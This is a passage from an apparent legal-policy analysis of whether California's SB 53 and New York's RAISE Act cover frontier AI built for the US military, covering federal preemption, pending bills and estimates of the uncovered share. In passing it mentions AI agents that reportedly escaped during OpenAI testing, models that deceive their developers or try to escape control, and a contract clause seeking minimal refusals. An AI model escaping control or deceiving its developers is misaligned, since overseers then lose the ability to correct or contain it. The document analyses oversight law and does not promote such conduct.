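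OpenAI's first public response did not raise a federal defense. Boone quotes a spokesperson who objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Intergovernmental immunity would help with that objection only if California had singled out OpenAI for its federal work. According to the complaint's introduction, the attack occurred during OpenAI's own testing. The introduction mentions no federal customer or order, which leaves little basis for a contractor defense. If the state served OpenAI on the day it sued, the deadline for removal to federal court would be 16 December.

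The suit matters for defense work because these broader laws lack SB 53's exceptions. Suppose the agents had escaped during an Air Force test whose contract required OpenAI to use the flawed testing environment. The contract could displace conflicting duties under SB 53, but its contract clause does not apply to nuisance or unfair competition claims. Against those claims, OpenAI would have to rely on federal law and show that the Air Force had ordered or authorized the arrangement that let the agents out.

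Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. In November four nonprofits filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order, not damages. If a state court ordered a developer to stop testing a model that the Pentagon had hired it to build, the developer could argue, as GEO did in *Newsom*, that the state was controlling a federal operation.

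## Whether Congress or the President has overridden state AI laws

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. It could do so for every developer, including those with no military customers, whereas contractor defenses excuse only particular acts that the military ordered or authorized. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it left SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforceable.

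### What counts as an override

Only valid federal law can override a state law, so a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to override one. No statute lets the President set aside state AI laws.

Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, as the Supremacy Clause would require anyway. A contract term can satisfy section 5(d), but a developer relying on section 5(e) must identify federal law that preempts the duty.

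Anyone checking for an override should find the federal text, confirm that it is in force, and compare its wording and exceptions with the state duty at issue.

| Federal action | Does it displace a duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act? |
| --- | --- |
| A statute in force whose preemption clause covers the duty | Yes |
| A regulation that Congress authorized, if it conflicts with the duty | Yes |
| A court order against enforcement | The law stays on the books, but the state can't enforce it against anyone the order protects |
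| A grant agreement in which the state promises not to enforce its law | No, but the attorney general may stop enforcing it |
| An executive order that instructs federal agencies | No |
| A federal list of objectionable state laws | No |
| A bill, a discussion draft or a reported deal in Congress | No |

### The executive order of December 2025

The White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) consists of instructions to federal officials. Its opening section says the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, which implies that the order does not create one itself. Section 8 directs two presidential advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

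Section 3 required the attorney general to create a task force within 30 days whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It suggests arguing that a state law interferes with interstate commerce in a way the Constitution forbids, or that federal regulations already preempt it, and it leaves room for any other legal objection. The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026 in a Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

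The first two arguments look weak against SB 53. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states, and no federal regulation yet requires frontier developers to make comparable disclosures. A free speech challenge is more plausible. Section 4 of the order requires the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A similar ruling against SB 53 would help both commercial and military developers, but it would not rest on federal supremacy.

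Commerce was supposed to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that it had not, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, said in June that the list was still unpublished. Publishing the list wouldn't invalidate any law, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Justice Department would have to sue and persuade a court to block the law. The department doesn't need to wait for the list, because the order lets its task force challenge other laws too.

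Section 6, the part of the order closest to SB 53, has been held up because the list has not been published. Within 90 days of its publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace state duties if Congress has given the FCC power over AI models, but that is doubtful. The FCC had already asked about preempting state AI laws in September 2025. State attorneys general objected that the laws at issue are not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have not had to defer to an agency's view of its own powers.

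Section 5 of the order also tells Commerce to withhold some broadband funds from states with onerous AI laws, and tells agencies to consider making grants depend on a state's binding promise not to enforce such laws. If California made that promise to win a grant, its attorney general might stop seeking penalties under SB 53 while the grant lasted. But the law would still exist, and an engineer fired for reporting a danger could probably still sue the developer.

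### Lawsuits since the order

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order criticizes by name. That law imposed duties on developers and users of AI systems that help decide matters such as mortgages, school admissions and hiring. The AI company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the suit later that month. The intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department itself argued that the law compelled discrimination in violation of the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument is of little use against SB 53, which doesn't regulate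 discrimination. Colorado had repealed its law by July, according to Sequeira's (2026) *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party.

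There was no known federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. Two Republican members of Congress wrote to Commerce in February to complain about the RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026), but New York replaced that version of the law in March. A suit may be more likely once the new version takes effect in January, so a developer should check the federal dockets in both states before assuming there is still no suit.

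The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November 2026, but this one's job is to coordinate enforcement cases involving AI, not to challenge state laws (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The annual defense bill

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters of preemption then tried to use the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill. Congress nearly always passes this yearly bill, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The compromise text did not include their proposal, despite Trump's support for it, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

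The fiscal 2026 law did direct the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, and these could indirectly affect state duties. If a requirement became a contract term and conflicted with a security promise in the developer's framework, the developer could rely on section 5(d) or the *Boeing* decision, but only for the model supplied under that contract. The fiscal 2027 bill needs checking for both kinds of provision.

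### The June discussion draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, states could still apply general laws and regulate models' deployment and later use.

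SB 53 doesn't divide cleanly along that line. The framework duty mostly concerns development, since it covers how a company tests and secures its models. But the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so California could argue that the reporting duty survives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call notes that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

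The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Neither news account mentions an exemption for defense work.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of their plan as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The bill has no three-year limit. Section 9 would forbid a state to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk.

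The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or obligations beyond those in the federal act, in which case a state could keep any duty that matched a federal one. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to override more than either reading allows. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The clause also bans enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws. Still, a court would interpret the statute, not the summary, and deleting "new" would remove the doubt.

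Even on the sponsors' reading, some state law would remain. SB 53's employee protections are outside the three areas, and the federal bill contains no replacement for them. The federal bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

The bill has no general exemption for defense or intelligence work. A developer that supplies a model to the Air Force would owe the same federal duties as any other, with these differences:

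| Subject | Treatment of defense work in the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risk | Excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as the state laws do |
| Transparency report | The developer may delay publication for a deployment that is confidential for national security reasons, if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment |
| Redactions | Allowed for national security, but Commerce gets the unredacted document |
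| Incident reports | No exception; they go to Commerce in confidence within 72 hours |

The public would learn less about a secret military model than under the state laws, while the federal government would learn more. A developer that released the model only in confidential deployments would never have to publish the report. But theft of the model's weights or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt, whereas the state laws generally require death or injury.

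Sending reports to Commerce would also make classified information easier to handle, because federal officials can hold the necessary clearances. But the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, which would partly recreate the problem. It calls for rules on secure transmission but doesn't expressly exclude classified reports, so those rules would have to exclude them.

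States that opted in could also sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A defense contractor couldn't defeat such a suit by arguing that federal law displaces a duty imposed by the state, because the duty would be federal. The contractor would need an exception in the act or protection under another federal statute, such as the Defense Production Act's immunity for complying with federal orders.

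Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The section does not exempt models in military use. If Commerce thought a model was about to escape its developer's control, it could order the developer to stop supplying the model to anyone, including the Air Force. A state that issued such an order would probably violate the Supremacy Clause. Replacing the state laws with this bill could therefore leave defense developers more tightly regulated than they are now.

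### Work that neither level of government covers

If a federal law preempted state AI laws but exempted defense work from its own duties, neither state nor federal duties would cover that work. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with an amendment exempting models built for the military from its reporting duties, but left the preemption clause in section 9 unchanged. California could no longer require an incident report about such a model, and the developer would not have to report to Commerce either. Only the Pentagon's contracts and internal rules would still apply to the model.

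Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no delayed start, so it would displace state duties on the day the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system. In the meantime, a developer might have no duty to publish a framework or report most incidents, whether the model was commercial or military.

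The bill also defines large developers differently from the states, by requiring at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years as well as $50 million in revenue. A defense-focused company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over those three years would count as large in both states if it had trained a frontier model, but not under the federal bill. It could lose its state duty to publish a framework without gaining a federal one.

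The proposals compare as follows, including Senate talks reported in September and House plans from November 2026 that would keep stronger state laws:

| Proposal | Would it displace state duties? | Would its own duties cover defense work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June draft | Yes, for three years, if a law specifically regulates model development | Probably, with no exemption reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes in three areas, subject to the doubt about "new" | Yes, with confidential treatment for some reports |
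| Senate talks | Reportedly yes | Unknown without a text |
| November House plans | Not where state law is stronger | Depends on the final wording |

The Senate talks involve the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a model's release. A defense exemption in such a bill would determine whether the military could still get a model that the government considered too dangerous for the public.

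An exemption for defense work would do less harm under the House approach, because federal law would set only a minimum and the state duties would still apply to that work, subject to the existing constitutional limits.

### The arguments and the new Congress

Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially new ones, and weaken the United States in competition with China and other rivals. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. This argument is less persuasive for frontier safety than for AI law generally, because the three state frontier-safety laws are so similar.

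Opponents mostly object to preempting state laws, not to having a federal law. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

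National security is a better reason to require reports to a federal agency than to preempt state AI laws generally. State offices can't normally receive classified information, so it makes sense to send classified reports to a federal agency. Congress could provide for that without changing the states' rules for commercial models. It took a similarly narrow approach in section 803 of the FISA Amendments Act, which blocked state inquiries into companies' assistance to intelligence agencies but left the rest of state telephone regulation in place.

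A general override would also last only as long as Congress wanted, while the narrower limits on state power over defense work would continue. If the June draft became law on 1 March 2027, its ban on state laws regulating AI development would expire on 1 March 2030. California could then enforce all of SB 53 again, including against military developers, though those developers would still have to keep classified facts out of their reports.

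None of the 2026 bills was close to passage after the November elections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to pass a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

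## How much frontier development falls outside the state laws

Congress has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so both still cover frontier development except where specific defense work displaces a specific duty. How much development falls outside them depends on how much of it is defense work of this kind and how many duties still apply to that work.

### Four defense projects

Suppose a San Francisco company with $10 billion in yearly revenue has trained a frontier model and released it to the public. In March 2027, when both laws are in force, four defense projects are under way:

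- **The Navy sale.** The company sells the Navy the public model, unchanged, for paperwork on an unclassified network.
- **The Army version.** The company fine-tunes a version on intelligence reports under a direct contract with the Army. The changes are substantial. The Army classifies how well the version performs, but not its existence.
- **The repair model.** A defense firm licenses the public model and fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations to plan aircraft repairs.
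- **The Air Force model.** The Air Force trains its own frontier model from scratch, with its own staff and computers.

| Project | Framework | Transparency report | Summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navy sale | Applies: the company trained the model | Applies: the company published it at the public release | Applies: they concern the company's own use | Applies: a military customer is no excuse |
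| Army version | Partly: an Army order can displace a promise | Partly: the company redacts classified results | Partly: classified facts stay out | Partly: only unclassified facts can go to a state |
| Repair model | Partly: the original company's framework covers the model it licensed out | Doubtful: the defense firm probably isn't a frontier developer | Doubtful: same reason | Partly: the original company reports what it discovers |
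| Air Force model | Does not apply: a state can't supervise federal research | Does not apply: an agency is not a "person" | Does not apply: same reason | Does not apply: a state can't compel an agency to report |

Some of these entries would change if the facts were slightly different, for example if the Army classified the existence of its version or the defense firm did far more fine-tuning.

The doubts about the repair model come mainly from the states' own definition of a frontier developer, not from federal supremacy. A hospital chain that fine-tuned the same model with the same amount of computing would raise the same doubts. The estimates below still count the repair model, so they are slightly too high.

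Most military use of frontier AI today seems to resemble the Navy sale or the Army version. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had added two more commercial chatbots to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Vincent describes the versions on the portal as government-tuned. Each developer's existing transparency report may be enough if the tuning is slight, but if it is substantial, the developer needs a new report when it delivers the tuned version.

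### What to count

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one counts developers or their work. The state laws place duties on developers, and a company that sells to the military still owes all of those duties for its other work. The San Francisco company, for example, keeps every duty for its public model when it adapts a copy for the Army. Nearly every leading US developer has worked for the Pentagon, so excluding them all as "defense companies" would wrongly suggest that the laws reach almost nobody.

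The share of frontier developers outside the state laws is therefore close to zero. A company that sold only to the military might be an exception. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection, a startup with a Pentagon agreement for classified networks, had not yet released an AI model publicly. Even a company that never released a model publicly would still be a private developer, and its defense work would be treated like the Army version rather than the Air Force model.

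Counting models or training runs gives erratic results because the numbers are small and the runs vary greatly in size. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, only three models were above California's thresholds around the time SB 53 became law. That count is now out of date, but one additional secret military model would then have made up a quarter of the total. If a developer trains one public model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then fine-tunes it for nine military units with 10^24 operations each, nine of its ten training runs are military, but they use only about 3 percent of the computing.

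Computing power is the best measure of development because the statutes use it to define a frontier model and it roughly tracks how much effort goes into building one. But developers and agencies rarely publish the figures.

Revenue is easier to find but understates government use. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced a deal offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA 2025). A revenue-based measure would count that deal as almost nothing, however many officials used the model.

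Counting deployments corrects for this. According to Warren, the Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI tools within five months, writing tens of millions of prompts. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. Although large for a government program, these numbers are small for the industry. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and 1.3 million is less than 0.2 percent of that. Most of these government users also get their AI tools through arrangements similar to the Navy sale, where all the state duties still apply.

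### The formula

Whatever the unit, the uncovered share is

U = Σ w × (1 − c)

where w is an activity's share of the total and c is the fraction of the state duties that survive for it. The sum runs over all frontier development, commercial and military.

The table of projects gives a crude way to set c. Each entry scores 1 if the duty applies, 0.5 if it applies partly or doubtfully, and 0 if it does not, and c is the average across the row. This gives a c of 1 for the Navy sale, 0.5 for both the Army version and the repair model, and 0 for the Air Force model.

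To illustrate the formula with invented weights, suppose 97 percent of frontier computing goes to commercial models, including those the military buys unchanged. Another 2.5 percent goes to adapting models for defense, and the remaining 0.5 percent goes to models the government trains itself.

| Activity | w | c | w × (1 − c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial models | 97% | 1 | 0% |
| Models adapted for defense | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.25% |
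| Models the government trains | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| **Uncovered share (illustrative)** | | | **1.75%** |

With these weights, the uncovered share stays small however courts resolve the legal doubts. If they resolved every doubt in the states' favor, so that c for adapted models rose to 1, the share would fall to 0.5 percent. If the states lost every time, it would rise to 3 percent. Litigation over the meaning of "strictly" in SB 53's contract clause could hardly move the total by more than a percentage point or two.

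A change in who trains the models could raise the uncovered share much further, even if the law stays the same. If the government started a training project that took 20 percent of all frontier computing, and the remaining 80 percent were divided as before, the uncovered share would be 20% + 0.8 × 1.75%, or 21.4 percent, because the state duties wouldn't apply to the project at all.

The formula's weak point is c, which averages across duties as if they were all equally important. A developer's promise to guard its weights surely matters more than a published list of supported languages. c also depends on the state, because California's SB 53 yields to federal contract terms and New York's RAISE Act does not. If a duty counts as surviving when either state can enforce it, c will rise for some adapted models on 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect.

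### Contract ceilings and money spent

Contract data is the best public evidence on the size of defense work. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may pay under it, and an obligation is the amount the government has legally committed to pay so far. People often mistake the ceiling for money spent.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, for a combined $800 million (CDAO 2025). HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists only $1,999,998 obligated to OpenAI when its agreement began, and still about $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling, as of 31 March 2026. By then an amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar.

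HigherGov shows that at least one of the other three awards started the same way, with $2 million obligated in August 2025. OpenAI got more from a smaller agreement with U.S. Cyber Command. The command awarded it $3.5 million in October 2025 for training on an AI platform and, according to HigherGov, obligated the whole sum at once. Poulson calls this the company's largest public payout from the federal government in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

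The $5.5 million in OpenAI's two agreements is less than Anthropic's average hourly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing.

| Defense money | Amount per quarter | Compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
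| One $200 million ceiling, paid in full over two years | $25 million | 0.15% |
| All four ceilings, paid in full over two years | $100 million | 0.6% |
| Every federal AI contract, by money obligated | About $700 million | About 4% |

The last row comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which covers 1,743 federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly 99 percent of it at the Defense Department, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion. Those obligations average about $700 million a quarter over the 31 months from September 2023 to March 2026.

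Four percent is far too high an estimate of the share of frontier developers' revenue that comes from defense work. Most of the contracts it counts are not for frontier models, and it compares them with Anthropic's revenue alone. Frontier contracts are very likely less than 1 percent of the whole industry's revenue. The share that falls outside the state laws is smaller still, because many of the duties apply even to adapted models.

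The value of the newest deals is harder to estimate. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and xAI's owner, SpaceX. DefenseScoop (2026) described the deals as signed formal agreements, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing details. Not all eight are in the business of training frontier models. Oracle, for example, mainly supplies software and cloud computing, so its share of the money is a poor measure of how much frontier development the Pentagon pays for.

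Demand for military AI is clearly growing faster than these obligations suggest, but money for software is tight. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that the military buys most of its command software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran has drained. The emergency request that the White House sent to Congress in June included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president's own directives call for. (Lackey works for Onebrief, a company that sells such software, and he acknowledges its interest in the funding.)

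### Who owns the computers

Revenue is a poor guide to the models the government trains for itself, because nobody sells them. Ownership of AI computers is a better guide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in its worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, up from about 40 percent in 2019.

The remaining 20 percent includes foreign governments, universities and public research centers that have nothing to do with the Pentagon, so it isn't an estimate of the uncovered share. Owning a fast computer also doesn't mean training a frontier model on it. Livermore's El Capitan is powerful enough to train one but is mainly used for nuclear weapons research. There is no public sign that any federal agency has trained a frontier model, and the figure for government training could well be zero.

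The Pentagon wants to own much more AI hardware. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and highly secure data centers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Officials want to replace what the budget documents call "scattered clusters" of processors, which suggests the military's present capacity is modest.

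Other accounts of the same budget give different totals. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion budget line for computers that the government would own and control outright. The three figures may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

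Even the largest Pentagon figure looks small next to private spending. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic were the only private developer, the Pentagon's share of the combined total would be about 3 percent at $29.5 billion and about 5 percent at $46 billion. The government would have to commit roughly $224 billion to reach 20 percent. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the money goes to buildings rather than processors, but adding other private developers would only make the government's share smaller.

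The Pentagon could own 3 percent of the hardware and still do less than 3 percent of the training, because it would need many of the new computers to run the commercial models it is hurrying to fit into battle management, threat detection and logistics. If it used its whole 3 percent to train its own frontier models, the illustrative uncovered share would rise from 1.75 to about 4.7 percent.

Congress may not provide the money. The $4.2 billion line and the $46 billion both depend entirely on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Pentagon had hoped for about $350 billion from that bill. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that Senate appropriators were already pessimistic about it. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going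 to happen".

Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the bill would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation money into the regular defense budget, with priority for missile defense, drones and munitions. It is unclear whether any of this would pay for AI computers. Any update to the estimate should be based on the AI hardware funded in the final spending law, because a request that Congress never funds adds nothing to w.

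### What secrecy hides

All these figures leave out secret government work. A classified program may not appear in a public contract database, and a military unit that gets a model through another contractor may leave a record only under that contractor's name. Even public records can be hard to access, and Poulson notes that viewing the Cyber Command award requires a registered account on the federal procurement website.

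Less is public about the terms than about the prices. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the May agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full contracts, and for any differences between the companies' terms, by 20 July.

Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that his outlet, The Intercept, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get some of the earlier contracts. It received more than 400 pages on the 2025 awards and their later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Only one document, for OpenAI, covered deployment on a classified network. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents in September.

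A dispute over one of those documents shows how hard it would be for a state to work out c. The document contained a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would turn down as few military requests as possible. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the final agreement does not include it.

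Whether a contract is signed or still a draft could determine whether an SB 53 duty applies, because under section 5(d) only an actual contract term can displace a duty. If the government's own lawyer could not say with confidence which text was in force, California's attorney general is unlikely to be able to tell from outside. Estimating c for classified work therefore requires guessing at the contract's terms, even when its existence is public.

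Secrecy probably hides less about the total amount of computing. A secret project equal to 2 percent of Anthropic's spending commitments would cost about $18 billion. It would need tens of thousands of scarce processors and a lot of electricity, which suppliers, utilities and satellite companies could notice. Classified training inside a developer's existing data centers would be much harder to spot, since it would look like any other work from outside. So a hidden government-run frontier project seems unlikely at present, but developers could be devoting several times as much computing to military versions as outsiders would guess.

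Allowing for all this, the uncovered share is probably below 2 percent by computing power and well below 1 percent by revenue. The computing estimate is less certain. It assumes that there are no government training projects beyond those known, of which there are none, and that fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Reinforcement learning for military tasks could weaken the second assumption because it can use far more computing than traditional fine-tuning.

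### A small share of the work and a larger share of the risk

A low figure may be falsely reassuring, since a small amount of defense work could pose much of the danger. A model with 500 users who plan cyberattacks may be more dangerous than one with 5 million users who write emails. The formula can account for this by multiplying the weight of each defense activity by its relative risk, meaning the catastrophic risk per unit of that work divided by the catastrophic risk per unit of commercial work, and then rescaling the weights to add up to 100 percent.

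| Relative risk of defense work | Uncovered share of the risk, with the illustrative weights |
| --- | --- |
| The same as commercial work | 1.75% |
| 3 times as high | 5% |
| 10 times as high | 14% |
| 100 times as high | 44% |

Nobody has measured this multiplier, but it could be well above 1. The "minimal refusal rates" clause shows that someone at the Pentagon at least wanted a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Military users can also reach targets, weapons and secret data that ordinary customers can't. If something goes wrong on a classified network, fewer outsiders can see it.

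The usual reply is that most defense models begin as commercial ones. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January strategy calls for purchasing criteria that would give it the latest models within 30 days of their public release. By then, the developer should have published a transparency report on the model and assessed it under its own framework. The state can also learn a good deal about the military copy from tests of whether the public model can help build a pathogen or tries to escape its developer's control.

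The reply works well for dangers already in the original model. If a model has learned to deceive its developer, it will probably still do so after some fine-tuning on Army data. For foreign spies who want the weights, the developer's servers are as good a target as the Army's, and the framework covers how the developer protects its servers. One commercial safety assessment can therefore reduce the risk from a dozen military versions that state officials will never hear about.

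It works much less well for dangers that the adaptation creates, because an assessment of the public model is less informative the more the military version differs from it. A public report may truthfully state that a model refuses to help with malware, but this is little use if the military version has lost those refusals. The 2025 agreements went beyond buying finished products. Biddle reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included "warfighting" and automated decision-making, and that these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

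The multiplier is also lower because both laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, which leaves out much of the harm that people fear from military AI. The relevant dangers are mostly accidents, escapes, theft and unlawful misuse.

The military's tools are also sometimes less capable than what the public can buy. An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's portal could not yet connect to an email inbox or run AI agents the official had built. This comparison is with the unclassified portal and may not hold for the tools that combat units use.

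A multiplier of 3 seems easier to defend than one of 100, if only because so many of the same models are already in commercial use, including for cybersecurity. But the multiplier for a few projects could be very high even if the average is low. A single military cyber model with its safeguards removed might matter more than all the rest of the uncovered share, and calculations based on computing or revenue would not show this.

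### What would raise the share

The uncovered share would grow if the government trained more models, developers trained more models in secret, or the government took over a developer. The table applies the formula to several possibilities, each starting from the illustrative 1.75 percent.

| Change | Uncovered share |
| --- | --- |
| Developers use 10 percent of frontier computing for classified training, with half the duties surviving | 6.6% |
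| The government runs a project with 20 percent of frontier computing | 21.4% |
| The government nationalizes a developer with 25 percent of frontier computing | 26.3% |

Classified training is probably the most likely of these. Developers now usually train a model for the public and adapt it afterward. A developer might instead train one on secret data from the start, or keep a model with dangerous cyber abilities for the military alone. No earlier public report would then exist, and the commercial-first reply would fail. Most of the duties would survive in some form, because the developer would still be a private company training a model in its own business. That is why 10 percent of computing adds only about 5 points to the total. But they would be hard to enforce, because a state can't easily check a framework against a model it doesn't know exists.

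Federal data centers would raise the share only if the government used them for its own training. A private company that leases federal land still has nearly all its state duties, so ten private data centers on Air Force bases might leave U almost unchanged. By contrast, the government would own the AI Arsenal's computers. Developers of commercial models would keep their duties if the Pentagon only ran those models there, but none of the state duties would apply if the Pentagon's own staff trained a new frontier model on the computers.

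The share of frontier development outside the state laws could also rise without any new construction. A federal agency might rent a fifth of a private company's computers and have its own engineers train a model on them. The company would own the hardware but would not be the model's developer, because it did not train the model. Contract records would show a cloud-computing purchase, and someone who looked only at who owns data centers would miss the project.

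Nationalization would have the largest effect because it would remove a developer's commercial work from the state laws as well as its defense work. If the government bought a developer and made it part of a federal agency, the agency might keep selling the same chatbot to customers in Los Angeles, but California could no longer require a framework or an incident report unless Congress consented. The share of frontier development outside the state laws would rise by almost all of the developer's former share, even if its military contracts had been small.

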